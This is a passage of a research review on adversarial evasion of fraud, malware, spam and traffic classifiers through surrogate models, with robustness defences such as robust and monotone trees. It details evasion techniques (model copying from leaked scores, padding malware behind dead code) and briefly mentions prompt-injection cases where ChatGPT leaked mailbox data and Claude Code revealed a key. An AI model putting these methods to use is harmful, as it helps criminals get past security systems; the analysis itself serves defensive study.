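*FRAUD-RLA* also argues that surrogate attacks are extremely hard to apply to card fraud, because an attacker can rarely get labelled fraud data. A mimicry attack, which makes a fraudulent payment resemble the customer's ordinary ones, needs data only on genuine payments. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool for such attacks and confirmed that they were feasible on data from one of the largest Italian banks.

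In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) tested several fraud detectors on two real bank datasets. Between 60% and 100% of the frauds evaded detection, depending on the detector. Giving the attacker more knowledge of the system made no significant difference until that knowledge was complete. The datasets contained only legitimate payments, so the researchers simulated the fraudsters' behaviour, and the evasion rates depend on how realistic that simulation was.

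The review *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes how the attacker in the 2020 study designs frauds against a stand-in model called the Oracle. It describes the Oracle only as a machine-learning model. The study is therefore good evidence that surrogates can be useful against fraud detectors, but not that a neural surrogate works better than any other.

### Which parts of a connection belong to the attacker?

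*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of network traffic by how much control an attacker has over them. An attacker at one end of a connection directly controls the bytes and packets he sends. He can influence connection rates indirectly by changing his behavior across many connections. He can't control the bytes that the other computer returns or the delays in the network. Across five datasets, the attacker directly controls between 14 and 27 features, about a third to just over half of the total.

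Li's attack changes only the directly controlled features and freezes the rest. On average across the perturbation budgets, its main gradient-style version made LightGBM, a program for training boosted trees, misclassify between 7.5% and 47.8% of the connections it had classified correctly. These rates include ordinary traffic that LightGBM mistook for an attack. The surrogate was XGBoost, so these rates measure transfer from one tree ensemble to another. Li tested a neural surrogate only against language models, where it did about as well as XGBoost.

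A row can be unrealistic even if some of its features are frozen. In one dataset, the attack can change the bytes sent while the sending rate stays frozen, which is possible only if the duration changes in proportion. Freezing features also gives up any advantage the attacker could get by changing his connection rates. Li acknowledges that the method doesn't enforce whole numbers or relationships between features, and doesn't check that the attack traffic would still work.

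On the oldest dataset, rounding packet counts and other whole-number features reduced the attack's success rate by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 or more, but had almost no effect at small budgets. Li also compared the attack with random changes to the same features, using a language model as the target. On traffic from internet-connected devices, the guided attack succeeded 60.7% of the time and random changes 45.2%. A random-change baseline is therefore still needed when an attack changes only features the attacker controls.

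### Malware that still runs

Results like the rounding check suggest that real-world constraints weaken the attack. The clearest evidence that it remains possible comes from malware. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector, a linear support vector machine, by adding pieces of legitimate apps to malicious ones. For each feature that the detector associates with harmless apps, their tool finds code with that feature in a real app and copies the code and its dependencies. Before adding it to the malware, the tool inserts the code into a minimal app to see which other features it brings.

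The tool then adds the most useful pieces until the detector labels the malware harmless. It places each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the phone never runs the added code and the malware works as before. The condition is designed to be hard for analysis software to recognise as false. To avoid suspicion, the tool rejects any piece that would add more than one permission or any permission that Android classes as dangerous. The researchers also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator.

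The tool's 100% success rate in evading the detector excludes the malicious apps on which it crashed. Creating each evasive app took minutes on average. The experiment shows that real apps can meet the four conditions, but it does not test whether an attack built on a surrogate would meet them, because the attacker knew the detector completely.

Surrogates help some attackers plan changes to real files. In a malware-evasion competition described in *Against All Odds* (2020), attackers tried changes on their own models before testing them on the real defence, though these models need not have been neural networks. Pierazzi and colleagues also discuss an earlier attack by Rosenberg and others that comes closer to cross-family transfer with working programs. It used a neural network's gradient to choose harmless system calls to add to Windows malware, and monitoring confirmed that the program's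 original calls still worked. The altered malware also fooled random forests and support vector machines. But Pierazzi and colleagues note that the method left traces that simple checks without machine learning could detect, so it didn't fully meet their condition on preprocessing.

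## Have deployed systems been attacked through surrogate models?

Researchers have used surrogates against commercial products several times. In one case the surrogate was a neural network and the target was probably a classical model. It is much less clear whether criminals do the same. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, rates transfer attacks as "Demonstrated" in its July 2026 edition. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines this rating as meaning that a technique has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. A higher rating, "Realized", is for techniques used by an attacker in a real incident. Going by these ratings, MITRE has no confirmed case of a criminal using a surrogate of any kind to build adversarial examples.

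### Digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues attacked models on two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and Google Cloud Prediction. Customers uploaded labelled data, the service trained a model on it, and customers could then send the model new inputs. The researchers uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits. Both resulting models classified about 92% of unaltered test digits correctly.

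The researchers then trained surrogates on the hosted models' labels, using the same query method as on their own classifiers. They ignored the confidence values that Amazon also offered. They altered 10,000 test images using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each hosted model misclassified. The middle column gives the results with alternating steps and sampling.

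| Target and surrogate | 800 queries | 2,000 queries | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, neural network | 87.44 | 95.68 | 96.78 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | 96.19 | 95.83 | 96.43 |
| Google, neural network | 84.50 | 91.57 | 97.17 |
| Google, logistic regression | 88.94 | 97.72 | 92.05 |

With 800 queries, the number used for the paper's main results, the neural surrogates did worse than logistic regression surrogates. With 6,400 queries, they did slightly better against Amazon's model and clearly better against Google's.

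Papernot and colleagues didn't know what kind of model either service used. While analysing their results, they found Amazon documentation that described Amazon's model as multinomial logistic regression, the version for more than two classes. The neural network's results against Amazon are therefore a clear case of cross-family transfer to a classical model. Google never disclosed its method. Its model may have been similar, since it was about as accurate as Amazon's, but different kinds of model can be equally accurate.

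The experiment has no random-change baseline, but this matters less for logistic regression than for trees. The model adds up one weighted term for each of the 784 pixels. If all the weights were the same size, a step with every sign right would move the sum by 784 units, while a step with random signs would typically move it by about √784 = 28 units because most of the terms would cancel. Real weights vary in size and a surrogate gets some signs wrong, but the gap is so wide that random changes are unlikely to explain error rates near 90%.

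A more serious limit is that the researchers had trained both target models themselves on rented platforms. Neither model protected anything, so a long run of strange queries carried no risk. The experiment shows that keeping the type of model secret is a poor defence, but it gives little evidence about whether an outsider could get 800 useful answers from a bank's model.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to defend the model on Google's service. They added their adversarial examples to the training data and had Google train a new model, which classified 91.25% of unaltered digits correctly. Then they trained a new neural surrogate on that model's labels. Adversarial examples made with the surrogate fooled the new model 94.2% of the time with 800 queries and 100% of the time with 6,400, up from 84.50% and 97.17% before the retraining. The retraining didn't help, though one run is too little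 to show that it made the model weaker. The researchers suspected that Google was using a simple kind of model that can't be trained to resist such attacks, but they had no way to check.

### A copied spam filter

A much more realistic example is an attack on the email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. The filter left its model's scores in email headers, the technical lines that most readers never look at. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published the code they used to collect these scores and build what they call a copy-cat model.

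According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and recorded their scores, which generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer emails. They trained a neural network to predict the score from the words in an email, then used the network to find words that raised the score, such as "asset", or lowered it, such as "software". Using these findings, they wrote malicious emails that got higher scores from the real filter.

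The target may well have been a classical model. In 2006, Proofpoint employees Sharma and Lewis wrote in *Exploiting Spammer's Tactics of Obfuscations for Better Corporate Level Spam Filtering* that the company's MLX engine used logistic regression as its learning algorithm. Pearce and Landers copied a score from the same engine in 2019. Proofpoint could have changed the algorithm in between, and neither its reply to the attack nor the ATLAS entry gives the type of model it used then.

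MITRE's public list of software vulnerabilities includes the attack as *CVE-2019-20634*, which covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepts that all versions were affected but rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company says that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine had no part in detecting viruses or other malware.

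ATLAS describes the attack as having bypassed the filter. This is hard to reconcile with Proofpoint's account, although the two are partly compatible because an email with a better score may still not reach the inbox. The ATLAS entry doesn't include the number of emails that got through when the filter would otherwise have stopped them, so the attack's practical success is unknown. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down that success.

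Proofpoint says most of its customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient. An attacker who pooled scores from many mailboxes over several weeks would then be copying a mixture of models, some of which no longer existed. The company also says it changed its spam rules every five minutes. Any surrogate can remain useful after small changes to its target, but the attacker would have to keep checking that it still matched.

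It's also unclear how much the neural network contributed. If the engine was still a logistic regression on words, each word added or subtracted a roughly fixed amount, so a much simpler analysis of the same scores, such as comparing the average score of emails with and without a word, might have produced a similar list. The leaked scores probably helped the attackers more than the choice of surrogate did.

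### Antivirus products and other targets

In 2021, researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's malware detection models without using inside access to it. MITRE ATLAS reports that the product computed a file's features on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. The researchers took apart the local software and learned which features the model used. They scanned a collection of malware and clean files to get labels, trained surrogates of several designs, and used a gradient-based method to alter malicious files while keeping their harmful content. Most of the altered files evaded the real model.

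This is the most complete attack of its kind in the catalogue, because it combines a gradient on a surrogate with real files and a production target. But the target may not have been a classical model. The entry's title includes the phrase "antimalware neural networks", and its text describes the target only as a machine-learning model. The attack also depended on learning the features from the software, which anyone who buys the product can do. A bank computes its features on its own servers, so a fraudster can't learn them this way.

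Other surrogate attacks in ATLAS had neural targets. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services by querying them, then used the copy to build inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change words or drop sentences. A team at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a surrogate for a deep-learning detector of malware traffic, using about 60 million packet headers. They evaded detection by removing header fields, chosen by hand, that this traffic doesn't usually need. It's unclear from the entry whether they finally evaded the surrogate or the production model.

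Attackers with better access to the target model didn't need a surrogate. In 2019, the security company Skylight bypassed Cylance's malware detector after turning on detailed logging in the product, which exposed how the model scored files. The researchers found a second model that could overrule the first, and they added to malware the attributes of harmless files that the second model trusted. In another exercise, a Microsoft team broke into an internal service by conventional means, took the model and its training data, and prepared the attack offline.

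### How real attackers have evaded models

ATLAS gives its "Realized" rating to a much simpler technique, manual modification, in which the attacker changes an input by hand and relies on knowledge of the model or trial and error. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of an ATLAS entry, describes an example. A commercial detector looked for phishing sites by comparing the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands. Analysts found pages in its logs on which phishers had altered the logo. They counted eleven kinds of change, and the most common were a different style for the company's name (25 times), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). These changes fooled the image-comparison model, but other parts of the system still caught the pages.

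Two fraud cases in MITRE ATLAS were equally low-tech and much more profitable. One man got past an automated identity check to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, and collected at least $3.4 million. His forged driving licences showed him in a wig, which he also wore in the selfies. In China, two people got past a tax office's face-recognition system with software that turned still photographs into moving video, and made $77 million from fake invoices.

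These were image systems, but Sharma and Lewis document the same pattern against a classical model. In 2006, spammers were evading Proofpoint's deployed logistic-regression filter by misspelling words, such as "ca$in0" or "cassiino" for "casino". The company had collected nearly 68,000 of these disguised words by hand. When it added a detector for them, the filter missed half as much spam in a test on 400,000 spam messages and wrongly blocked hardly any more of the 112,000 legitimate ones. This suggests that disguised words were probably responsible for much of the spam that had been getting through.

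### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In the 2022 position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that academic research on adversarial examples had drifted away from practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. The position paper was a collaboration between universities and industry, so some of the group were well placed to have heard of such an attack.

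*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that surrogate attacks are practical against deployed intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic. Outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, and operators don't set up these systems to answer outsiders' queries. The tight links between traffic features also make the attacks harder. Blind changes are more practical, according to the paper, because an attacker can make them with little effort and no knowledge of the model.

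The objection that the target hides its gradient doesn't apply to transfer attacks, since the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient instead. An attacker who can't query the target can still train a surrogate on their own labelled traffic. The hardest objection to answer is that random changes might work just as well. Most experiments on tree ensembles have left out a random-change baseline, so they can't show that using a surrogate works better.

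Sceptics also question who would want to carry out the published attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would do so. This criticism is fair for the Amazon and Google experiment, since nobody profits from a misread digit, but weaker for the attack on Proofpoint, because many criminals want to get malicious emails past a filter.

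A defender of the research could reply that it is hard to tell how an attacker chose his changes. Suppose the bank's trees pass a fraudulent payment of €499 and the customer complains a week later. The bank now knows that its model was wrong, but the payment would look the same whether the fraudster guessed that €500 was a threshold, heard it from another criminal or worked it out on a neural network. Likewise, analysts could see that someone had blurred the phishing logos, but they inferred from how simple the changes were that a person had made them by hand.

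Companies also have little reason to publicise a successful evasion, and a catalogue can fall behind even when incidents are public. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS rates phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice) as only "Feasible", its lowest level, which means the technique has worked in research. Yet the same entry lists reports of actual frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A rating of "Demonstrated" for transfer attacks is therefore weak evidence that criminals don't use them, and no evidence that they do. The same gaps in reporting would also hide manual evasion, yet reports of it appear repeatedly.

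Even if Apruzzese and colleagues are right that real attackers don't compute gradients, some could still be testing attacks on surrogate models. An attacker can make random changes and keep those that lower the surrogate's score. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers such an attacker, who follows the same search as the paper's gradient-based attack but picks candidate changes at random. The paper found that the gradient is good at identifying the changes that matter. On a surrogate, though, this mainly saves computing time, because the attacker can query his own model without being blocked.

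### When would a surrogate pay?

The argument about cheaper methods comes down to cost, and a simple calculation shows what would have to change. Suppose a criminal makes n attempts, each success is worth V, simple tricks work with probability p₁, and changes chosen with a surrogate work with probability p₂. Building the surrogate costs C, including the data and the time. It pays for itself if

n · V · (p₂ − p₁) > C

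In an invented example, each successful attempt brings in €600, and attempts succeed 30% of the time with simple tricks and 40% with a surrogate. The surrogate therefore gains the fraudster an extra €60 per attempt on average. If it costs €20,000 to build, he needs at least 334 attempts to recover the money, and if it costs €1,000, he needs 17. This suggests why a lone fraudster with a few stolen accounts would stick to simple tricks, while a gang with thousands of accounts might build a surrogate. If the surrogate worked no better than simple tricks, no number of attempts would recover its cost.

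Some parts of these attacks already take less effort than they used to. Tabular foundation models remove most of the work of training a surrogate, and researchers often release their tools. Pearce and Landers published their code and the scored emails they collected, so anyone who wanted to copy the 2019 version of the filter could skip the slowest part of the work.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, could lower C further by writing the code, training the surrogate and testing the results. No incident or experiment described here shows an agent doing this against a malware or fraud classifier. In two cases that MITRE ATLAS added in July 2026, agents were the targets. In one, researchers used hidden instructions to make ChatGPT leak data from a user's mailbox, and in the other they got Anthropic's Claude Code to reveal a secret key.

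Cheaper automation wouldn't necessarily make surrogates more attractive, because it also makes the alternatives cheaper. ATLAS notes that generative AI already lets criminals run targeted phishing on a larger scale and clone a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. A fraudster who can cheaply persuade account holders to make the payment themselves has less need to steal their accounts and disguise the payments. Each payment still has to get past the bank's model, but it comes from the customer's own device with the customer's approval, so it may look less suspicious than anything the fraudster could design on a surrogate.

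## Can the classical model itself be made harder to fool?

An operator can train a tree ensemble so that an attacker has to make a larger or more expensive change to an input to flip the ensemble's answer. This helps whether the attacker uses a surrogate, queries the system or has stolen a copy of the trees, because it moves the decision boundary itself. The resulting ensemble usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

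### Thresholds that are harder to cross

Ordinary training tries many thresholds for each feature and keeps the one that best separates the classes, even if some examples lie very close to it. Suppose a bank trains a single split on the amount of a payment. Its data contain legitimate payments of €100, €200, €300 and €550 and fraudulent ones of €600 and €700. Ordinary training puts the threshold at €575, midway between €550 and €600, and classifies all six payments correctly.

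Now suppose every amount can change by up to €100. The €550 payment can rise above €575 and the €600 payment can fall below it, so in the worst case the split classifies only four of the six correctly. Robust training compares thresholds by this worst case, in which any example within ε (here €100) of a threshold may move to whichever side makes the split worse. The best threshold is then about €425. The nearest payments are €125 away, so none can cross it, and the split classifies five of the six correctly with or without an attack. It misclassifies the legitimate €550 payment, so the bank would now always flag that customer.

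This worst case includes an honest customer who raises his payment until it looks like fraud. If only the fraudsters alter their payments, the €575 threshold also gets five out of six right. The bank then has to choose between missing the €600 fraud and flagging the €550 customer, and the robust rule gives it no basis for that choice.

With 30 examples near a threshold, there are 2³⁰ ways to place them on its two sides, so training programs use shortcuts to search for the worst case. For boosted trees, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* checks only four cases: the examples all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead place the examples one at a time, each on the side that makes the split worse. On four datasets, their method found a worse case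 than the four-case shortcut did for at least 88% of candidate splits.

Robust training moves thresholds away from the places where they are easiest to cross. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, ordinary boosted trees trained to tell handwritten twos from sixes had many thresholds close to 0 or 1, the ends of the pixel scale, like the one at 0.002 in Demontis and colleagues' forests. After robust training with ε = 0.3, nearly all the thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7.

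### What robust trees gain and lose

The same paper compared four methods of training boosted trees. The table shows the percentage of test records that the trees from each method classified correctly, both unaltered and under attack. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest change to any one feature. The genetic records describe RNA sequences.

| Data | Ordinary trees | Trained on adversarial examples | Four-case robust splits | Trained on a provable bound |
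|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, ε = 0.3 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 100.0 / 73.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
| Diabetes, ε = 0.05 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 73.4 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
| Genetic records, ε = 0.025 | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.1 / 75.2 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |

These figures come from an exact attack with full access to the trees. For each record, a solver determines whether any change within ε makes the trees give the wrong answer. A transfer attack limited to the same ε can't cause more wrong answers, whichever surrogate it uses.

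On the tumour data, training on the provable bound raised robust accuracy from 19.0% to 93.4% without reducing accuracy on unaltered records. On the diabetes data, it raised robust accuracy by 19.5 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered records by 4.6 points. On the genetic data, the ordinary trees scored 62.4% under attack, which is worse than ignoring the input and giving every record the same label. Two thirds of the records belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would score 66.7% under any attack.

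A model that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust, and robust training can push a model towards doing that. Chen and colleagues trained a robust random forest to recognise engine misfires, which make up about 10% of their records. The average smallest change needed to fool it was nearly four times as large as for an ordinary forest, while accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 92.3%. But the accuracy and false-positive rate imply that the share of misfires detected fell from about 92% to about 19%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the robust forest rarely predicts a misfire. A bank that judged a fraud model only by its accuracy and robustness could end up with one that misses most fraud.

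The gains are also smaller on some large datasets. On a particle-physics dataset with over ten million training records, the four-case method lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9%. The average change that a label-only attack needed rose from 0.014 to 0.022, which is only about 2% of a feature's range.

Training also takes longer. The provable method's worst-case training time grows with the square of the number of records n, while XGBoost's grows with n log n. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* describes this as a relatively small drawback. But for a million payments, n² is about 50,000 times n log n, so a bank might have to train on a sample. Researchers were still working on training efficiency in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025).

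### What a guarantee for a tree ensemble covers

The provable method bounds the ensemble's worst-case score. For a given input, it finds the leaves an attacker could reach in each tree by changing the input within ε, then adds up the scores of the least favourable of these leaves from each tree. If the total still gives the right answer, no change within ε can fool the ensemble.

Suppose three trees give a fraudulent payment scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, for a total of 1.1, and a positive total means fraud. If the lowest scores the fraudster can reach within ε are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, they add up to 0.1, so the trees will flag the payment whatever he changes within ε. If the third tree's lowest score were −0.6, the total would be −0.1 and the method would give no guarantee. The trees might still flag every version of the payment within ε, because the lowest leaf in one tree might require an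 amount below €500 and the lowest leaf in another an amount above €550, and no payment can meet both conditions.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences as often impractical because they need so much computation. Exact answers for large tree ensembles have this problem. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, the solver ran out of time on the particle-physics and web-spam data. The bound takes much less computation because it needs only one pass through each tree's leaves. For trees trained to have a good bound, it was within half a percentage point of the exact result on all eight datasets tested.

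A guarantee of this kind is much more useful than a list of failed attacks. The label-only attacks described earlier sometimes made changes 14 times larger than necessary, so a better search may fool an ensemble that resists them. The bound covers every row within ε, including rows that no attack has tried. It also covers every real payment that produces one of those rows, so the operator doesn't need to know which rows a fraudster could create.

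The guarantee covers only changes no larger than ε. The limit that Djilani and colleagues used for changes to loan applications let the attacker move one feature by half its range, which a guarantee with ε = 0.3 doesn't cover. A fraudster who creates a payment from scratch has no original to stay close to, so the payment may not be within ε of any the bank has checked.

The treatment of categories is easier to overlook. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* assumes continuous features. If a bank records a new payee as 1 and a known payee as 0, switching between them changes the feature by 1. A guarantee with ε below 1 therefore doesn't cover this switch, which a fraudster may try first.

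The percentages also apply only to the test records. A figure of 93.4% means that the trees classify that share of the test set correctly and that no change to those records within ε can alter the answers. If next year's fraud looks different from the test data, the trees could catch a much smaller share of it, even if nobody alters records to evade them.

### When some changes cost more than others

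A single ε treats all features alike, but a spammer can remove a hashtag for free and has to pay for another server. Chen and colleagues replace ε with a separate range for each feature, [x − l, x + h], where l and h are the largest decrease and increase that training allows for. An analyst rates the cost of each change to the attacker as negligible, low, medium or high, and cheaper changes get wider ranges. The ranges can also depend on the class. For example, legitimate payments could have a range of zero, because honest customers have no reason to make their payments look like fraud.

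They tested this on links that users had posted on Twitter, using 25 features. Spammers usually host their malicious pages on "bulletproof" servers, whose operators tolerate abuse, so Chen and colleagues gave a high cost to changes that would require more of these servers. Their attacker had a full copy of the boosted trees and searched for the cheapest change that would evade them. He paid

cost = Σ w · |change in the feature|

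with a weight w of 1 for changes of negligible cost, 2 for low and 4 for medium. High-cost changes had an infinite weight, so he could never make them.

| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate links flagged | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, narrow ranges | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, wider ranges | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Same range for all, ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
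| Same range for all, ε = 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| Same range for all, ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |

Chen and colleagues' headline result is the 10.6-fold rise in attack cost with the wider ranges. The narrow ranges seem the better choice, because they raised the cost almost as much with half the false alarms. Using the same range for all features raised it further still, but only by flagging far more legitimate links. Cost-aware training therefore gives more robustness for a given rate of false alarms, and an operator who didn't mind false alarms could get a more robust model without it.

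Even a cost of 0.106 is low in absolute terms. On average, it is equivalent to moving one feature of negligible cost by about a tenth of its range. Widening the ranges doesn't reliably help either. With the widest ones in the same group, the attack cost fell to 0.034 and the model flagged 9.6% of legitimate links. The robust models also had 150 trees of depth up to 24, while the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth 8, so the training rule may not account for the whole difference.

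All of this depends on the analyst's estimates. If a spammer finds cheap hosting, they can make a change that the experiment gave an infinite weight, and the model offers less protection than its attack cost suggests. *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* relies less on such estimates because it uses the data, including the features' correlations and importance, to set different budgets for different features. It reports better robustness to realistic attacks on malware, credit-risk and spam models.

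### Monotone models

Malware writers can add harmless content to a program much more easily than they can remove the parts that do the damage. A monotone model helps against such additions because its score never falls when a chosen feature rises. Formally, if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x). An attacker who can only raise features therefore can't lower the score, even with a surrogate.

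A monotone logistic regression model has no negative weights. Suppose an ordinary model gives a weight of 2 to a suspicious file operation and −1.5 to a library common in harmless programs, and flags a file if the total is above 1. Malware with the suspicious operation scores 2, but adding the library lowers its score to 0.5, so it is no longer flagged. Without the negative weight, it still scores 2 however many such libraries the attacker adds. For boosted trees, XGBoost enforces monotonicity by limiting the values in each branch so that the side of a split with the higher feature value never gets the lower prediction.

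Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector with boosted trees. They dropped five of 13 feature categories, including network addresses and file-header metadata, mostly because an attacker could easily change them in either direction. They also rewrote some of the remaining features. If each packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) had its own feature, an attacker could lower one feature by switching packers, so they used a single feature that records whether the program uses any packer. A trusted company's signature suggests that a program is harmless, so they reversed the signature features, setting each to 1 if a particular trusted company has not signed the file.

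Their data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained on older scans and tested on newer ones at five dates. An ordinary model with all the features detected 74.6% of malware on average and flagged 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone model detected 61.9% and flagged 1.0%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 points in detection the "cost of security", but it reflects both the monotone rule and the removal of about half the features. They don't report how much each contributed.

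An operator can recover most of the loss by running the monotone model alongside an ordinary one and flagging a program if either model does. In one combination, the monotone model alone detected 56% of malware and the pair detected 73%, with 1.1% of harmless programs flagged. An attacker who only adds content to a program can evade the ordinary model, but the pair will still flag the 56% that the monotone model detects.

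That promise follows from the mathematics, so it covers attacks the researchers didn't try, as long as the attacker makes only the changes they listed as easy. An attacker can still rewrite the malware so that it does the same damage without a suspicious file operation or library call. Incer and colleagues expect this to take more work, but they don't measure how much. The rule also doesn't help with malware that the monotone model misses from the start. A model trained in March 2013 detected 57% of malware in the scans that followed, but only 44% in scans from June 2014, and by then it flagged 4.6% of harmless programs.

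In late 2018 Microsoft added monotone logistic regressions, inspired by Incer and colleagues' work, to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus. It later reported that each month one of its three monotone models protected about 200,000 devices from malware that nothing else caught. The company confirms that monotone models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs both.

Microsoft also reports that several malware families carried valid signatures from trusted certificates, often because criminals had impersonated real businesses to get them. This weakens the list of difficult changes, because Incer and colleagues assume that malware authors can't obtain a trusted signature. They limit the risk by trusting only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malware in their training data, but a certificate stolen from one of those companies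 would still lower a malicious program's score. Microsoft's monotone models don't use certificates.

Robustness also depends on how an operator combines the models. Incer and colleagues' pair keeps its guarantee because the ordinary model can't override the monotone one. Microsoft feeds the outputs of all its models into another model that makes the decision. If added harmless content lowers the ordinary models' scores, the combined score could fall too, unless the final model prevents it. Microsoft's figures come from its own monitoring of real malware, and it doesn't report a direct attack on the combined system.

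The idea also works for neural networks. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to logs of what a program does as it runs, so that each new line in the log can only raise the probability of malware.

Monotonicity fits payments less well, because a fraudster can raise or lower an amount as he likes. A bank could still make its model monotone in the amount, so that he would have to steal less to lower the score by changing the amount. But this would make the model easier to probe. If a payment of €499 passed, the fraudster would know that the same payment would pass at any smaller amount, and he could find the limit by binary search.

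### How the other defences were tested

If an operator tests a defence with examples from only one surrogate, the defence may do well only because the surrogate is poor. For instance, Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained image networks looked much more robust against ordinary surrogates than against surrogates that were also adversarially trained. A strong direct attack with full access to the defended model is a much harder test.

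Stronger regularisation made linear support vector machines harder to fool in Demontis and colleagues' white-box attack, because it made their gradients much smaller. This doesn't carry over to tree ensembles, where even shallow trees can have fragile thresholds. Robust training sometimes even needs deeper trees to stay nearly as accurate as ordinary training.

Removing the features that are easiest to alter is simple, but there is little evidence that it works on its own. Incer and colleagues combined it with the monotone rule. In the Twitter experiment, most of the features came from earlier work that had chosen them because they take money or effort to change, yet direct attacks still evaded the ordinary trees very easily. Features that are hard to change therefore don't protect a model much if its thresholds are too close to the data. A stricter selection might still work, because the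 data in this experiment included a few easily changed features, such as the number of hashtags.

In their digit experiment, Papernot and colleagues tested the five-model vote only against transferred examples, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who prepares for the vote. Incer and colleagues cite a more successful attack on a combination of models, in which Hu and others used a generative neural network to build malware examples that evaded a random forest, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a vote of such models. A mixture is more convincing when one model has a guarantee and can raise the alarm alone, as in the monotone pair, but the operator then also has to accept that model's false alarms.

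Adding transferred examples to the training data covers only one surrogate's mistakes, and the attacker can train another surrogate, as Papernot and colleagues did after their retraining on Google's service failed to help. Adding examples from a direct attack on the trees works better. It raised robust accuracy on all three datasets in the table of boosted trees above, although both kinds of robust splitting raised it more.

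*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests that adversarial retraining can leave boosted trees fragile because boosting never revises its early trees. In an earlier experiment, Kantchelian and others added new adversarial examples to the training data in each round of boosting. Only the later trees learned from the later examples, so the fragile early trees stayed in the ensemble. The resulting model was harder to fool by changing a few features a lot, but easier to fool by changing many features slightly. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that in earlier work on malware, retraining also drastically increased false alarms.

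An operator could also replace the trees with a neural network trained to resist attack. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* compares robust trees with such networks on images, because the researchers found no established tabular datasets for the comparison. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the best network listed had an error guaranteed to be at most 8.1%, compared with 12.5% for the trees. On pictures of clothing with ε = 0.1, the trees did better, with a bound of 23.2% compared with 30.7% for the best network. These results give a bank no clear reason to expect a network to be safer than robust trees on payments, and if it switched, its model would belong to the same family as the attackers' surrogates.

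## What can the operator do around the model?

An operator who can't retrain a model, or can't make it more robust without causing too many false alarms, can still control who sends it inputs, what the system reveals in reply and what happens to suspicious inputs. Many of these controls limit or monitor queries. They can stop an attacker who learns from the target's answers, but if the attacker builds the surrogate from their own data, there is nothing to detect until the finished adversarial input arrives.

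### Making the surrogate harder to build

Keeping the features secret can weaken even an attack that makes no queries. For example, a fraudster can't deliberately lower a count if he doesn't know that the bank keeps it. Features are easiest to keep secret when the operator computes them on its own servers. Kaspersky's product, by contrast, computed them on the user's computer.

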